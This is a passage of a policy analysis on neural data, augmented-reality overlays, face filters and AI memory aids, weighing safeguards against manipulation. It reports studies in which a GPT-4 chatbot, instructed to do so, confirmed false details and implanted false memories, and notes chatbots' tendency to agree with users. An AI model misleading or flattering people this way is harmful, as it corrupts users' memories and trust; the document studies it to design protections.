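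Jared Genser, the lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, prefers to protect neural data and the inferences drawn from them "from the start". The best reason is that nobody can list all the future uses of a recording on the day a company makes it. The tissue samples in the Chilean debate are a good precedent. A rule based on the data's source is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see a headset's electrodes but not what the company's servers do with the signal. The OECD's finding that companies rarely deal with data protection authorities strengthens this point.

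Colorado's law, which partly regulates data by its use, illustrates a risk of that approach. It applies only when a company uses data to identify someone, and hardly any consumer product does that. A longer list of purposes would cover more, but companies would still have an incentive to describe what they do in terms that are not on the list. A rule that applied to any inference about a person's mental state or health, whatever the sensor, would be harder to avoid.

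Genser's position already includes inferences, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether duties should begin when a company records a signal or when it draws a conclusion from it. Lawmakers could do both by requiring security and a right to deletion for any recording that could reveal a mental state, and separate consent before anyone infers one. EU law has moved some way in this direction. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

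Eye tracking shows how this would work. Some headsets follow the wearer's gaze so that they can sharpen the part of the image she is looking at. If the software discards the measurement a moment later, the company learns nothing about her, and asking for special consent would only add a formality. If the company wants to keep the measurements and estimate which advertisements interest her, it should have to ask her first, because it is using the same sensor for a different purpose.

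## Augmented reality and filters: effects and controls

An overlay can mislead people who mistake it for part of the street. Recent experiments show that people also act on overlays they know to be artificial. A control that marks virtual objects can prevent the mistake, but it can't stop people from acting on overlays they already know are artificial.

### How an overlay comes to seem real

Distal attribution is the process by which the brain treats a stimulus as part of the outside world. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, explains it with the example of a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud. She touches only the handle, and the signals from her hand could mean that the stick has gone soft. Her brain instead attributes them to the ground at the far end, and she adjusts her step.

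People can accept a virtual object as real if what they see, hear and feel is consistent. Rosenberg lists four conditions for this: the object has to stay in its place in the room, the person has to be able to handle it naturally, it has to interact believably with real objects, and sight, sound and touch have to match in time. In experiments at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between the senses could stop people from accepting an interactive virtual object as real.

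Moving a virtual object often breaks the illusion that it is real. If someone puts a virtual book on a real desk and it sinks into the wood, it no longer seems real. The software can stop the book at the surface, but the person may then feel that her hand is lower than the book appears to be. A brief touch sensation at the moment of contact can hide this mismatch.

Consistency matters more than picture quality in making an object seem real. A table in a dark room seems real even though it is barely visible, but it stops seeming real if someone's leg passes through it. Designers therefore can't assume that simple graphics are safe.

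Rosenberg uses distal attribution to separate annotating a view from altering it. A caption at the edge of a lens is an annotation, because the wearer experiences it as added on top of the scene. A virtual sign that stays fixed to a café wall as she walks past can become part of her idea of the street. Rosenberg classes current smart glasses as annotating devices. He thinks Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 have made convincing alteration available to consumers. Both headsets film the surroundings and show them on internal screens with virtual objects added.

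Face filters can change how someone sees another person without the precise tracking that a headset needs. On a video call, the viewer attributes the smile on the phone screen to the caller, even though the face is not part of the room.

### What Rosenberg forecasts

Most of the advertising Rosenberg describes is a forecast. He expects companies to sell virtual product placements, which are promotional objects inserted into one person's surroundings. A sports fan might see a passer-by wearing her team's jersey with an advertisement for a bar a few blocks ahead, while the person beside her might see something else.

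Rosenberg also expects simulated salespeople who persuade through conversation. In *Privacy Lost*, a short film from 2023, a couple and their son wear AI glasses in a restaurant, and each sees a different server. Each server reads the customer's expressions and persuades them to order more. Rosenberg doesn't consider this a threat to society in itself, but he fears that governments and others could spread propaganda in the same way. A simulated salesperson could also borrow features from the customer's face. Research has found that people trust a generated face more if it includes a small share of their own features.

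Augmented reality could also change how shops and streets look. Software might brighten the aisle with the most expensive goods, or put a virtual construction fence in front of a homeless encampment.

Rosenberg's main concern is the feedback loop, which he compares to a thermostat. In his example, a man who wants to buy a car is sitting in a coffeehouse. While he looks away, his glasses add a simulated couple at the next table, whom he takes for real customers. They start talking about the car they have just bought. The software tracks his gaze, pupils and breathing, and has the couple keep talking about the engine if that seems to interest him and stop talking about the sound system if it doesn't.

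Headsets can already track eyes and AI models can hold a conversation, but the complete system is still a forecast. So is Rosenberg's claim that AR devices could replace the phone as people's main interface within about five years. His engineering analogy for the loop has a weakness, because heating a room reliably raises its temperature, whereas a wider pupil may mean interest, alarm or dimmer light. Even so, a loop that often misread individuals could raise sales across a million users, which a sponsor would pay for.

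### Filters that change faces

The evidence is better for simpler alterations. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) recruited 31 single heterosexual people (average age 22) for 60 four-minute speed dates by video. Software secretly made each person's smile look slightly larger or smaller to the partner. Everyone had one date under each of four combinations: both smiles enlarged, both reduced, only their own enlarged, and only the partner's enlarged. They rated their interest on seven-point scales, first from a photograph before each date and again afterwards.

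People thought their partner liked them more when the software enlarged the partner's smile. The estimated effect was 0.33 points (standard error 0.13) after adjustment for how generously each person rated others and was rated by them. Attraction was highest when the software enlarged both smiles. It was more than 0.55 standard deviations higher than on dates when the software enlarged one smile and reduced the other, a difference psychologists usually consider medium-sized. People also rated the conversation higher when the software reduced both smiles than when it enlarged one and reduced the other.

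Yet ratings of how much the partner had smiled did not differ significantly between the conditions, and nothing in the debriefing suggested that anyone had consciously noticed the alteration. Asking people what they saw would therefore have missed an effect on how they felt.

The study lacks an important baseline because the software altered every date. It shows that some alterations led to more attraction than others, but not how any of them compared with an unaltered call. The group was also small and young, and the ratings measured first impressions. Some of the predictions failed. The researchers found no evidence that people copied the enlarged smiles, and couples' expressions were most synchronised when the software had reduced both people's smiles.

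If a dating company did this without telling its users, the influence would be undue under the five-question test, because users would not have chosen it and could not notice or undo it. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call covert control by a third party the "most dystopic scenario" for such filters. In the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024), the research team suggests that face and voice filters may need clear ethical guidelines, as deepfakes did.

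People may notice an exaggerated expression without finding it artificial. In *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, a 2016 experiment with virtual characters, participants agreed more strongly that their partner's character had smiled when software enhanced the smile (6.43 versus 5.24). They did not find the enhanced version significantly more or less realistic.

Beauty filters affect more than attractiveness. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people and asked 2,748 participants to rate the faces on seven-point scales. Each participant saw ten faces, never saw the same person both with and without the filter, and was not told that half the pictures were filtered.

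In a study by Gulati and colleagues, a filter raised the average attractiveness rating of photographed faces from 3.57 to 5.01. The typical rating went up for 96.1% of the people photographed and fell for none. Raters also judged the filtered faces to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. Average rises calculated from the lines fitted to the study's data were about 0.5 points for intelligence, 0.3 for trustworthiness and 0.7 for sociability, which are sizeable for a filter that adds no information about the person.

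People whose unfiltered photographs already scored 5 or more for attractiveness did not gain significantly in perceived intelligence or trustworthiness from the filters. Attractiveness also predicted perceived intelligence much less well among the filtered faces than among the originals. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could therefore weaken the bias in favour of attractive people. This would work only if nearly everyone used one, and anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage. Participants also rated women as more attractive but less intelligent than men, and filtering widened both differences.

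These were snap judgements of strangers in still photographs, so they don't show that a filter would get anyone a job. The effect on trust may also depend on the setting. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2023 study of men's dating profiles in which beauty filters made women trust the men less, even though the women found the men more attractive.

Most filters influence the person watching, not the user who turns them on. The five-question test can easily miss this. A reviewer who asked only the user would find that she had chosen the filter and could switch it off, even though the viewer might not know it was on.

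### Altered scenes in headsets

In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested altered surroundings on 26 people, who each did four tasks wearing an Apple Vision Pro. The researchers told participants that they were evaluating helpful apps and disclosed the manipulation afterwards.

| Task | What the app added | How many of the 26 it affected | What people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
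| Building with blocks | Copies of real blocks that started an advertisement when touched | All 26 touched a copy | 22 mistook at least one for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Images that disguised a bin, a cup and a file tray | 22 gave up on the bin, 17 on the cup and 7 on the tray | 11 knew the flowers on the bin were virtual |
| Choosing products | Logos, patterns and slogans on identical items | 22 or 23, depending on the product | Many knew the designs were virtual |
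| Walking a route | Virtual obstacles | 23 walked around at least one | Only 3 thought an obstacle was real |

The last two tasks matter most for safeguards. Twenty people avoided obstacles they knew were virtual. One sensibly explained that an obstacle might be hiding something real. In the shopping task, a participant said that even a fake pattern gave "a psychological boost". Distal attribution can't fully explain these results, because most people who changed their route had not accepted the obstacle as part of the world.

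In the desk task, the 11 people who recognised that the flowers were virtual assumed that the whole flowerpot was fake, and did not consider that a real bin might be underneath. An overlay can therefore hide a real object even when people know the overlay is virtual.

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but the 100% includes people who touched a copied block out of curiosity, so 85% is the better figure for that task. The study had no comparison group without alterations. The researchers argue that people wouldn't normally detour on a clear path and would choose each of two identical products about equally often. However, they counted a choice as influenced if either the selection or the person's explanation depended on the overlay, so the results don't show a rise from 50% to 85%. The purchases were also hypothetical, and walking around a virtual box in an empty room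 carries almost no risk, whereas stepping off a pavement to avoid one could be dangerous.

Satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem. Participants rated the shopping and walking apps about 80 out of 100 for usability, compared with about 70 for the other two, which disrupted their tasks more visibly. At first, participants attributed the copied blocks to a bug, a feature of the experiment or a way of funding the app, and none suspected an attack, though the cover story may have encouraged innocent explanations.

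Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment, SwitchAR, in which a headset replaced the live view of a room with a digital reconstruction. None of the 20 participants spontaneously noticed. They also cite a 2023 study in which Cheng and colleagues manipulated what 21 people saw and heard. Those participants reacted more slowly and blamed the oddities on technical faults. *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) reports a pilot in which three people drove a toy car through a miniature city while a headset changed the names on its buildings. Two did not notice and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. Three people are too few to estimate how common this mistake would be.

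### A distinct look for inserted objects

Rosenberg's simplest proposal is that promotional objects should look different from real ones, for example by glowing or shimmering. Simulated salespeople would also have to look different from human staff, say when they were promoting something, and name the sponsor. These rules would expose the couple in the coffeehouse and would probably have helped the 22 people who mistook copied blocks for real ones.

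A deceptive app can leave the marker out. Wang and colleagues therefore want the system to tag every object with its origin, so that the headset can distinguish objects in its scan of the room from objects added by an app. The device's operating system could then draw the markers itself. Piumsomboon applies a similar idea to annotations. In one of his examples, a firefighter's display distinguishes information dispatchers have confirmed from information the AI has inferred. Glasses could similarly label a building "pharmacy" if that has been confirmed and "probably a pharmacy" if the AI has inferred it.

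Permanent markers make virtual scenes less absorbing, which matters in games and films. Of the 26 participants, 18 preferred markers that depended on the situation, with stricter rules for consequential actions than for entertainment. Someone would then have to classify mixed cases, such as shopping games. A shimmering marker also attracts attention, so requiring one could make an advertisement more effective.

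Markers also leave several problems unsolved. People can know that an obstacle or a logo is virtual and still respond to it. When a system brightens a shopfront or removes a sign, there is no virtual object to mark. The flowerpot result suggests that a marker on a disguised object should show what lies underneath, perhaps by making the overlay transparent when the user reaches for the object.

### Limits on what software may cover or remove

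Arya, a system Lebeck and colleagues presented in 2017, uses a device's sensors to find important real objects, such as traffic signs, and changes any virtual content that would block them. A rule against blocking such objects is easier to enforce than a general ban on deception, because a tester can check whether a traffic sign is still visible. It also protects users who would not have noticed that the sign was missing.

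To follow a ban on covering safety signs, a device has to recognise them, which means keeping a camera running and accepting some errors. A strict ban would also prevent useful alterations, such as translating a warning sign for a traveller who can't read it by covering the original text. The rule could allow translations placed beside the original.

Limiting how virtual content covers real objects doesn't stop content that changes the meaning of a scene without hiding anything. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) gives the example of a virtual arrow that contradicts a hospital's emergency room sign but leaves the sign in full view. Wang and colleagues suggest that the operating system should also interrupt consequential actions, much as a phone asks before an app may use the camera. A confirmation before each purchase would be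 reasonable, but people stop reading prompts that appear too often.

Removing things from view needs a different rule from covering them, because users sometimes ask for removal. Rosenberg wants strict regulation of software that hides real things, such as the encampment behind the virtual fence. A complete ban would also outlaw a filter that hides spiders from someone with a phobia. A better rule would allow removals only at the user's request, and would keep traffic, exits and hazard warnings visible regardless. Users could still hide people they would rather not see, which raises a question of fairness to bystanders (see the section on consent).

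### An unaltered view with one gesture

Wang and colleagues propose a reality check, a gesture that bypasses every app and shows users their actual surroundings. On glasses with transparent lenses, the device only has to blank the display. On a headset, the user sees the room through cameras, so the operating system must supply the live picture and make sure that no app can replace it. The gesture should be the same in every app, because a frightened or confused user won't search through a menu.

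This control takes few resources and restores the unaltered view after almost any visual change, including brightening and removal. It needs exceptions where a sudden change could be dangerous. For example, an accidental hand movement should not turn off an overlay that a surgeon is using to guide an instrument.

The main weakness of a control that clears the view is that people have to suspect something before they use it. In the Vision Pro experiment, participants spotted differences only when they deliberately looked for them, and constant checking tired them. The device could help by briefly clearing the view itself before a payment. Even then, the overlay may have a lasting effect, since one participant still perceived a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit in it was virtual. Touch was a more reliable check than sight, but it only works on objects within reach.

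If a viewer could use the gesture to remove a caller's beauty filter, the caller would lose control over how she appears. A notice that a filter is on would tell the viewer enough without exposing her face. In the speed-dating experiment, neither person had asked for the altered smiles, so a real dating service that used them could not cite a person's choice of how to appear as a reason to deny either person the original picture.

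### A ban on feedback loops for persuasion

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on a user. He would also stop providers from storing behavioural data that they need only for a moment, limit the use of emotional data, and require devices to tell people when they monitor emotional reactions. The storage limit is the easiest of these to justify, because a headset has to track the wearer's hands to work but seldom needs tracking data from last month.

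Deciding what counts as persuasion is difficult. A fitness coach who changes the encouragement when a runner flags is using a feedback loop, and so is a salesperson who answers an objection. A ban on all adaptive conversation would remove tutors and coaches that users had chosen, as well as a simulated couple selling cars.

A narrower ban would be easier to defend. It would forbid software from adjusting sponsored or political messages in response to reactions the user can't readily control, such as pupil size, breathing and fleeting expressions. A simulated salesperson could still answer a question the customer asked aloud, and the coach could respond to a runner's heart rate as long as nobody else had paid for the advice. The ban would also apply to glasses without a display, because software can adapt a spoken recommendation as easily as an overlay.

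The ban would not cover slower methods. A company could test ten versions of a label on a million users and keep the most profitable one without reacting to anyone in real time. The ban would also not cover fixed alterations. The software in the speed-dating study changed each smile by a constant amount for the whole call, and the beauty filter never measured anyone's response, but both changed how people judged one another.

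Enforcement would also be harder than for a missing marker, because an inspector would need access to the software's objective and the signals it receives.

### Comparing the raw and displayed images

A detector can look for misleading overlays by comparing the camera's picture with what the user sees. For their detection paper, Xiu and Gorlatova built a dataset of 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. In 241 pairs, the virtual content changed the meaning of the scene by replacing information, hiding it or adding something false. The other 211 contained harmless virtual content that often looked similar. When 26 people checked samples of the labels, their average agreement was 4.53 out of 5.

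VIM-Sense extracts the text from both images in each pair and passes the text and images to an AI model. The model describes the real scene and the virtual content, then assesses whether the addition could mislead or harm someone. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly, with 26 missed manipulations and 24 false alarms. Accuracy was highest when a phrase had been replaced (95.16%) and lowest when a misleading symbol or object had been added (77.42%).

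Scores depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 75.00% and a small open model reached 54.65%, while answering "manipulated" every time would have scored 53%. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, so a current one would probably do better. Simply comparing the text scored 64.02%, but it took about one second instead of seven and was better at detecting hidden text. A device could run this quick check first and use the slower model for cases the check didn't resolve.

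In the seven seconds before the warning arrives, someone walking at a normal pace covers about ten metres. The delay was almost the same, 7.17 seconds, when Xiu and Gorlatova ran the system from an Android phone in 30 trials.

False alarms would be a larger problem in daily use than in the dataset, where more than half of the examples were manipulated. If only 10 of every 1,000 overlays on someone's glasses were misleading, the detector would catch about 9 of them and raise about 113 false alarms at the study's error rates, and most users would soon switch it off. Changing the model's instructions can shift the balance between missed manipulations and false alarms. When Xiu and Gorlatova told the model to assume that users are easily fooled, missed manipulations fell from 26 to 13, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125.

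The standard instructions also tell the model to assume that obvious virtual content won't affect users. That assumption reduces false alarms, but it conflicts with the Vision Pro experiment, in which people avoided obstacles and chose products because of overlays they recognised as virtual. The detector would probably also fail to flag a café that a sponsor had paid to brighten, since nothing in the picture would be false.

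Users must be able to trust whoever runs the detector. If the provider runs it, the provider can exempt its own sponsored content. If an outside company runs it in the cloud, that company receives pictures of the user's surroundings and the people in them. Both problems are smaller when testers run the detector on an app before release, using staged scenes instead of a customer's home. A seven-second delay hardly matters in such tests, and a reviewer can work through 113 false alarms.

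## Memory aids and edited records: effects and controls

Clearing an overlay from a display with a gesture doesn't undo its effect on memories it has already shaped. Stored records raise the same problem over a longer period, because people consult them days or years after an event, when they have little other evidence of what happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how information that arrives after an event changes what people remember of it.

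### How far suggestion goes

In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People who heard the verb "smashed" in the question estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, compared with 32 for "contacted". In a second experiment, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of the "smashed" group remembered seeing some, compared with 14% of people who heard "hit".

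Loftus later tried to implant a memory of a whole event. In 1995, she and Jacqueline Pickrell falsely told 24 people that, according to a relative, they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. The researchers judged that a quarter of the participants came to remember the event partly or fully. A team led by Gillian Murphy repeated the study with 123 people in 2023 and reported a rate of 35%.

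Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reviewed what Murphy's participants had said. In the Scientific American article *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they estimate that 5 people had a false memory, not 43. Only 14% of the participants said they remembered the event, and nobody recalled all six main elements of the story. Half of those counted as having a false memory had really been lost at some point or had been through something similar.

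Small details are easier to change. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1978 experiment by Loftus, who also co-authored the new paper. People watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which misdescribed a traffic sign. Misled participants picked the correct sign less often. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so a second experiment offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their choice, which left a smaller effect.

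A memory aid mostly handles small details, such as the dose a nurse named or who promised to book the tickets, so the doubts about implanting memories of whole events are only somewhat reassuring.

### Edited pictures

The most direct evidence on edited records comes from *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 200 people in the United States, split into four groups of 50. Participants spent two minutes looking through 24 unedited images, including news photographs, holiday views and a portrait of an astronaut. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of images.

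For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24 images. They added a military vehicle to one, for example, and changed a woman's expression in another. One group saw the edited set as still images and the other as five-second AI-generated videos. A third group saw videos made from the unedited images, and the control group saw the unedited images again. Everyone then answered a question about each original, with the relevant part of the picture masked, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A wrong answer counted as a false memory, but "unsure" did not.

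| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Compared with control | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images (control) | 2.27 | – | 4.54 |
| AI videos of unedited images | 2.84 | 1.25 times | 4.38 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 1.67 times | 5.03 |
| AI videos of AI-edited images | 4.64 | 2.05 times | 5.41 |

Confidence in the last group was 1.19 times the control group's. The groups did equally well on the 12 unedited images, so the edits caused the difference, rather than carelessness in one group. The evidence that videos had a worse effect than edited stills is weaker. The researchers do not report a significant difference in false memories between edited stills and videos made from them, although people who saw the videos gave fewer correct answers (5.26 against 6.47).

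In the video group, edits to people produced the most false memories, at 45.3% of answers compared with 19.0% in the control group. For edits to the surroundings, such as the time of day, the figures were 33.3% and 9.5%. Scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters gave no significant protection.

Participants took the memory test minutes after seeing the pictures, which were not from their own lives. Someone who attended a wedding also remembers the speeches and the food, which might help her reject a smile that software added to the bride. But people look at wedding albums many times over the years, and repetition could strengthen the effect. The study tested neither possibility. Participants may also have remembered both versions and confused which came first, a milder error than inventing something they never saw.

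All the pictures in the second set carried the vague label "AI-enhanced image", which didn't prevent false memories. The study can't show whether the label helped, because no group saw the pictures without it.

### Chatbots that confirm false details

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by much the same team. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group used an online form, the second a chatbot that read out the same questions, and the third a chatbot running on GPT-4 that also commented on the answers. The control group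 skipped the questions and went on to the memory test.

| Group | False memories the same day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of answers about the five false details, not of people. On the first day, the GPT-4 group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group. A week later it had 1.8 times as many, because the control group's false memories had increased. The first memory test asked about the same false details, which may have planted some of them. The GPT-4 group also remained more confident in its false memories (1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.68 for the control group).

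The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that only a few people had noticed it, and the participant later reported having seen one. The study therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people without such instructions. But chatbots tend to agree with their users even when they haven't been told to. If someone asks a memory aid, "I paid the plumber in March, didn't I?", a mistaken yes would work much like the confirmations in the experiment.

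Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, compared how conversation and written text affect memory. They gave 180 people an article, followed by an honest or misleading summary, a discussion with an honest or misleading chatbot, or nothing. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that misinformation in the conversation also reduced correct memories. Participants had only read about the events, so the findings may not apply to events they experienced themselves. The findings are still a reason to test a memory aid's spoken answers more strictly than its written summaries.

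The MIT Media Lab writes that AI has an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". None of the three experiments supports "unprecedented", because none compared AI with a human interviewer or with hand-edited pictures. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes an Irish study in which fake clips of film remakes misled about half of the participants, but text descriptions of the same invented films worked just as well. AI mainly changes the scale, since a phone can now edit every picture its owner takes.

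There seems to be no independent replication of the MIT experiments yet. A later study, *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), found that chatbots can also help memory. Mock witnesses who first gave a brief account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview with a person. Recalling something can strengthen the memory of it, so a memory aid could ask its user what she remembers before showing her the record.

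### From a recording to an answer

*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory aid that records speech, with consent, through a phone or web browser. For example, if a nurse tells a patient to take 15 milligrams of a drug with food, the patient can ask the aid that evening what she said.

Software first turns the speech into text and labels each speaker. In tests on recorded English, the transcription error rate was 5.7% for clear speech, 10.0% with a mild echo, and 12.3% for more difficult speakers and recordings. Nearly all the errors were wrong words, not missing ones, so "fifteen" could become "fifty" in a sentence that looks normal. If the software mixes up the speakers, it could also attribute another patient's remark to the nurse. The team, which works in Karachi, doesn't yet have a usable error rate for the mixture of Urdu and English that people speak there.

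A language model then picks out whatever the user may need later, such as tasks, dates, instructions and where people put things. It writes a short summary of each and skips the small talk. If a summary leaves out "with food", the answer will probably leave it out too. REMORA stores each summary with the time, the speaker, the original wording and a numerical code for its meaning, which lets a search for "tablets" find a record about "medicine".

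When the patient asks her question, REMORA ranks the records in separate lists by matching words, similar meaning, links to the people or things she mentions, and time and place. To combine the lists, it gives a record 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. A record that comes first in one list but is missing from the rest gets 1/61, or about 0.016, which is less than the 2/80, or 0.025, that a record gets for coming twentieth in two lists. The only record that names the drug could therefore rank below a vaguer one about medicine. The search also returns its best matches when nobody recorded the conversation she is asking about.

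Finally, a language model writes an answer from the top records. Its instructions are to use only these records, and to say that the memory is not available if they don't contain the answer. Another step shortens the text, which makes it easier to take in but can remove an important condition.

*Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) describes a similar system for pictures. A user wearing eye-tracking glasses looks at something and double-taps a ring, and a model describes the area around the point of gaze. On 50 hand-labelled images, answers based on the most detailed of these descriptions scored 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for answers based on descriptions of the whole image made without gaze data. When the system also kept pictures, scores peaked above 0.84. The text descriptions had evidently left out much of what a user might ask about.

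In a laboratory test with 16 people, saving a scene took 2.4 seconds with the glasses and 7.6 with a phone. Answers based on the phone's pictures scored slightly higher (0.73 against 0.66), but the difference could be due to chance. Three of the participants then spent ten minutes in a bookstore and saved 26 items. Answers based on the glasses' pictures scored 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a chest camera that recorded continuously, partly because the chest camera often pointed the wrong way. Three people are too few to settle whether the glasses or the chest camera is better.

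REMORA's developers wrote 250 test questions, including 70 about things nobody had said, but they have not reported the most important results: how often the system finds the right record, stays faithful to it, and refuses to answer when it should. In another project's pilot with ten people who had memory difficulties, direct questions usually retrieved relevant records. Neither project tested whether users later remembered the system's mistakes as their own experience (see the section on auditing).

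### Who wants these devices

People with memory impairment have the most to gain from memory aids. Jawaid and colleagues cite an estimate that 57 million people had dementia in 2019 and a forecast of 153 million by 2050. They write that people whose memory is declining tend to forget recent conversations first, but can often still act on a detail once reminded of it. A reliable answer about a dose or an appointment could help such a person keep living alone. Some researchers are also testing implants that aid memory (see the section on neurotechnology).

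The evidence for simple picture records is older. Microsoft's SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck, took photographs automatically. In 2007 Emma Berry and colleagues reported that a woman with severe memory loss after a brain inflammation could recall about 80% of events after reviewing the pictures, compared with 49% after using a written diary. This was one patient, and the pictures prompted her own memory, whereas REMORA supplies an answer instead. The people who most need these devices are also the easiest to mislead, because someone with severe memory loss has little chance of noticing a wrong answer.

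In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied public reactions to the Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025. It saves short clips when it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings or activity, and AI turns them into daily summaries and a searchable archive. The researchers analysed 5,053 social media comments in English and Chinese. Commenters in both languages hoped such devices would help relatives with dementia, but also compared the devices to dystopian fiction. Those writing in English also imagined using the record to win arguments with partners who denied what they had said. Those writing in Chinese worried more about employers and the government.

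The comments concern one product and come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common each view is. The idea of using the device to settle arguments still matters for safeguards, because errors and edits could then harm people other than the owner. Privacy concerns don't always lead people to reject recording devices. In a survey of 50 people for REMORA, 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 32 said yes or maybe to a listening assistant that records with consent.

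### Keeping originals and showing changes

A memory aid should keep each recording as the device captured it and save every summary, correction or enhancement as a separate copy. A provider can make tampering detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters that file. The hash has to be stored where the provider can't rewrite it. If the recording still matches its hash, nobody has changed it since the hash was calculated, though the camera may not have caught everything.

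Some phone cameras combine several shots or remove unwanted objects as they take a picture, so an unedited original may never exist. A memory aid should turn these features off or keep the separate shots. Full recordings take up storage space and contain other people's faces and voices. In the bookstore, the chest camera produced 1,064 megabytes of files and the glasses produced 5.4. Deleting originals after a month unless the user chooses to keep them would reduce both problems, but the user could no longer check older summaries against them.

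Memory aids should keep a visible history of corrections. REMORA saves each correction as a new version and keeps the old one. If the patient's daughter changes "fifty" to "fifteen", the aid can report the right dose and still show its original entry. The history should also show who made each change and when, because a relative can introduce errors as well as fix them.

Since a general "AI-enhanced" label didn't prevent false memories, the history should show exactly what changed, preferably beside the original. This may help, because *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people generally remembered corrections to false headlines, and that the corrections reduced belief in the headlines. Believing a headline is different from remembering an event, so a provider would still have to test its own design.

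### Linking answers to recordings, and refusing

Every answer should link to the moment in the recording that supports it. REMORA shows the conversation an answer came from, but can't yet point to the exact passage. Jawaid and colleagues regard the stored transcript as the user's protection against transcription errors. It is poor protection, because if "fifty" is a transcription error, it will appear in both the transcript and the answer, and users can only discover the mistake by listening to the recording. Many users won't open a link, so for answers about medicines and payments, the aid should play the clip along with the answer.

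If the record contains no answer, the aid should refuse to give one. REMORA currently relies on the language model to follow its instruction to refuse. Its developers want to add a minimum search score, so that the system refuses before the model writes anything if the evidence is weak. A high minimum will also block some correct answers. That is acceptable when someone asks about a dose of medicine, but less so when they ask for the title of a film, so the minimum should depend on the question.

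The wording of a refusal can also mislead. A patient who hears "that memory is not available" may conclude that the nurse gave no instructions. "I have no recording of that" is clearer, especially if the aid adds that it was switched off at the time.

### No sponsored recall

Nobody should be able to pay to influence what a memory aid retrieves. Suppose a user asks which restaurant she liked in Lisbon, and the aid puts a sponsor's restaurant first among the five she visited. She is asking because she doesn't remember, so she is unlikely to notice. A ban is safer than a "paid" tag, because she might forget the tag and still remember the sponsor's restaurant as the one she liked.

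Advertising could make memory aids free for people who can't afford a subscription, which matters because many people with dementia live on small pensions. A provider could still show advertisements elsewhere in the app, as long as they play no part in the answers and don't use the recordings.

### Deletion

Early versions of REMORA spread each memory across three databases. If a deletion failed in one, the user could still find the memory through a search. The developers moved everything into a single database, where deleting a record also removes its index entry, tags, links and any citations in earlier answers. They have not yet checked for copies in the logs of outside companies, including the one that transcribes speech.

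A right to delete doesn't conflict with unalterable originals, because the user may destroy a recording but nobody may secretly rewrite it. Whether a deletion should leave a visible gap is harder to decide. A gap would show a court that part of a record had been removed, but it could also endanger a woman whose violent partner checks her device. The aid could hide gaps in everyday use and show them only when the user exports a recording as evidence. Bystanders may also want recordings deleted (see the section on consent).

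### Comforting edits

Some users will ask for a less painful record, such as a widower who wants no hospital photographs in his daily summaries. People have long put upsetting pictures away, and he knows what he has asked for. Pataranutaporn and colleagues go further, suggesting that therapists could show patients a series of altered images to make a traumatic memory less distressing. They report no clinical trial of this, and avoiding reminders can prolong a fear, such as a fear of spiders. For now, such treatment should remain with therapists who can watch for harm.

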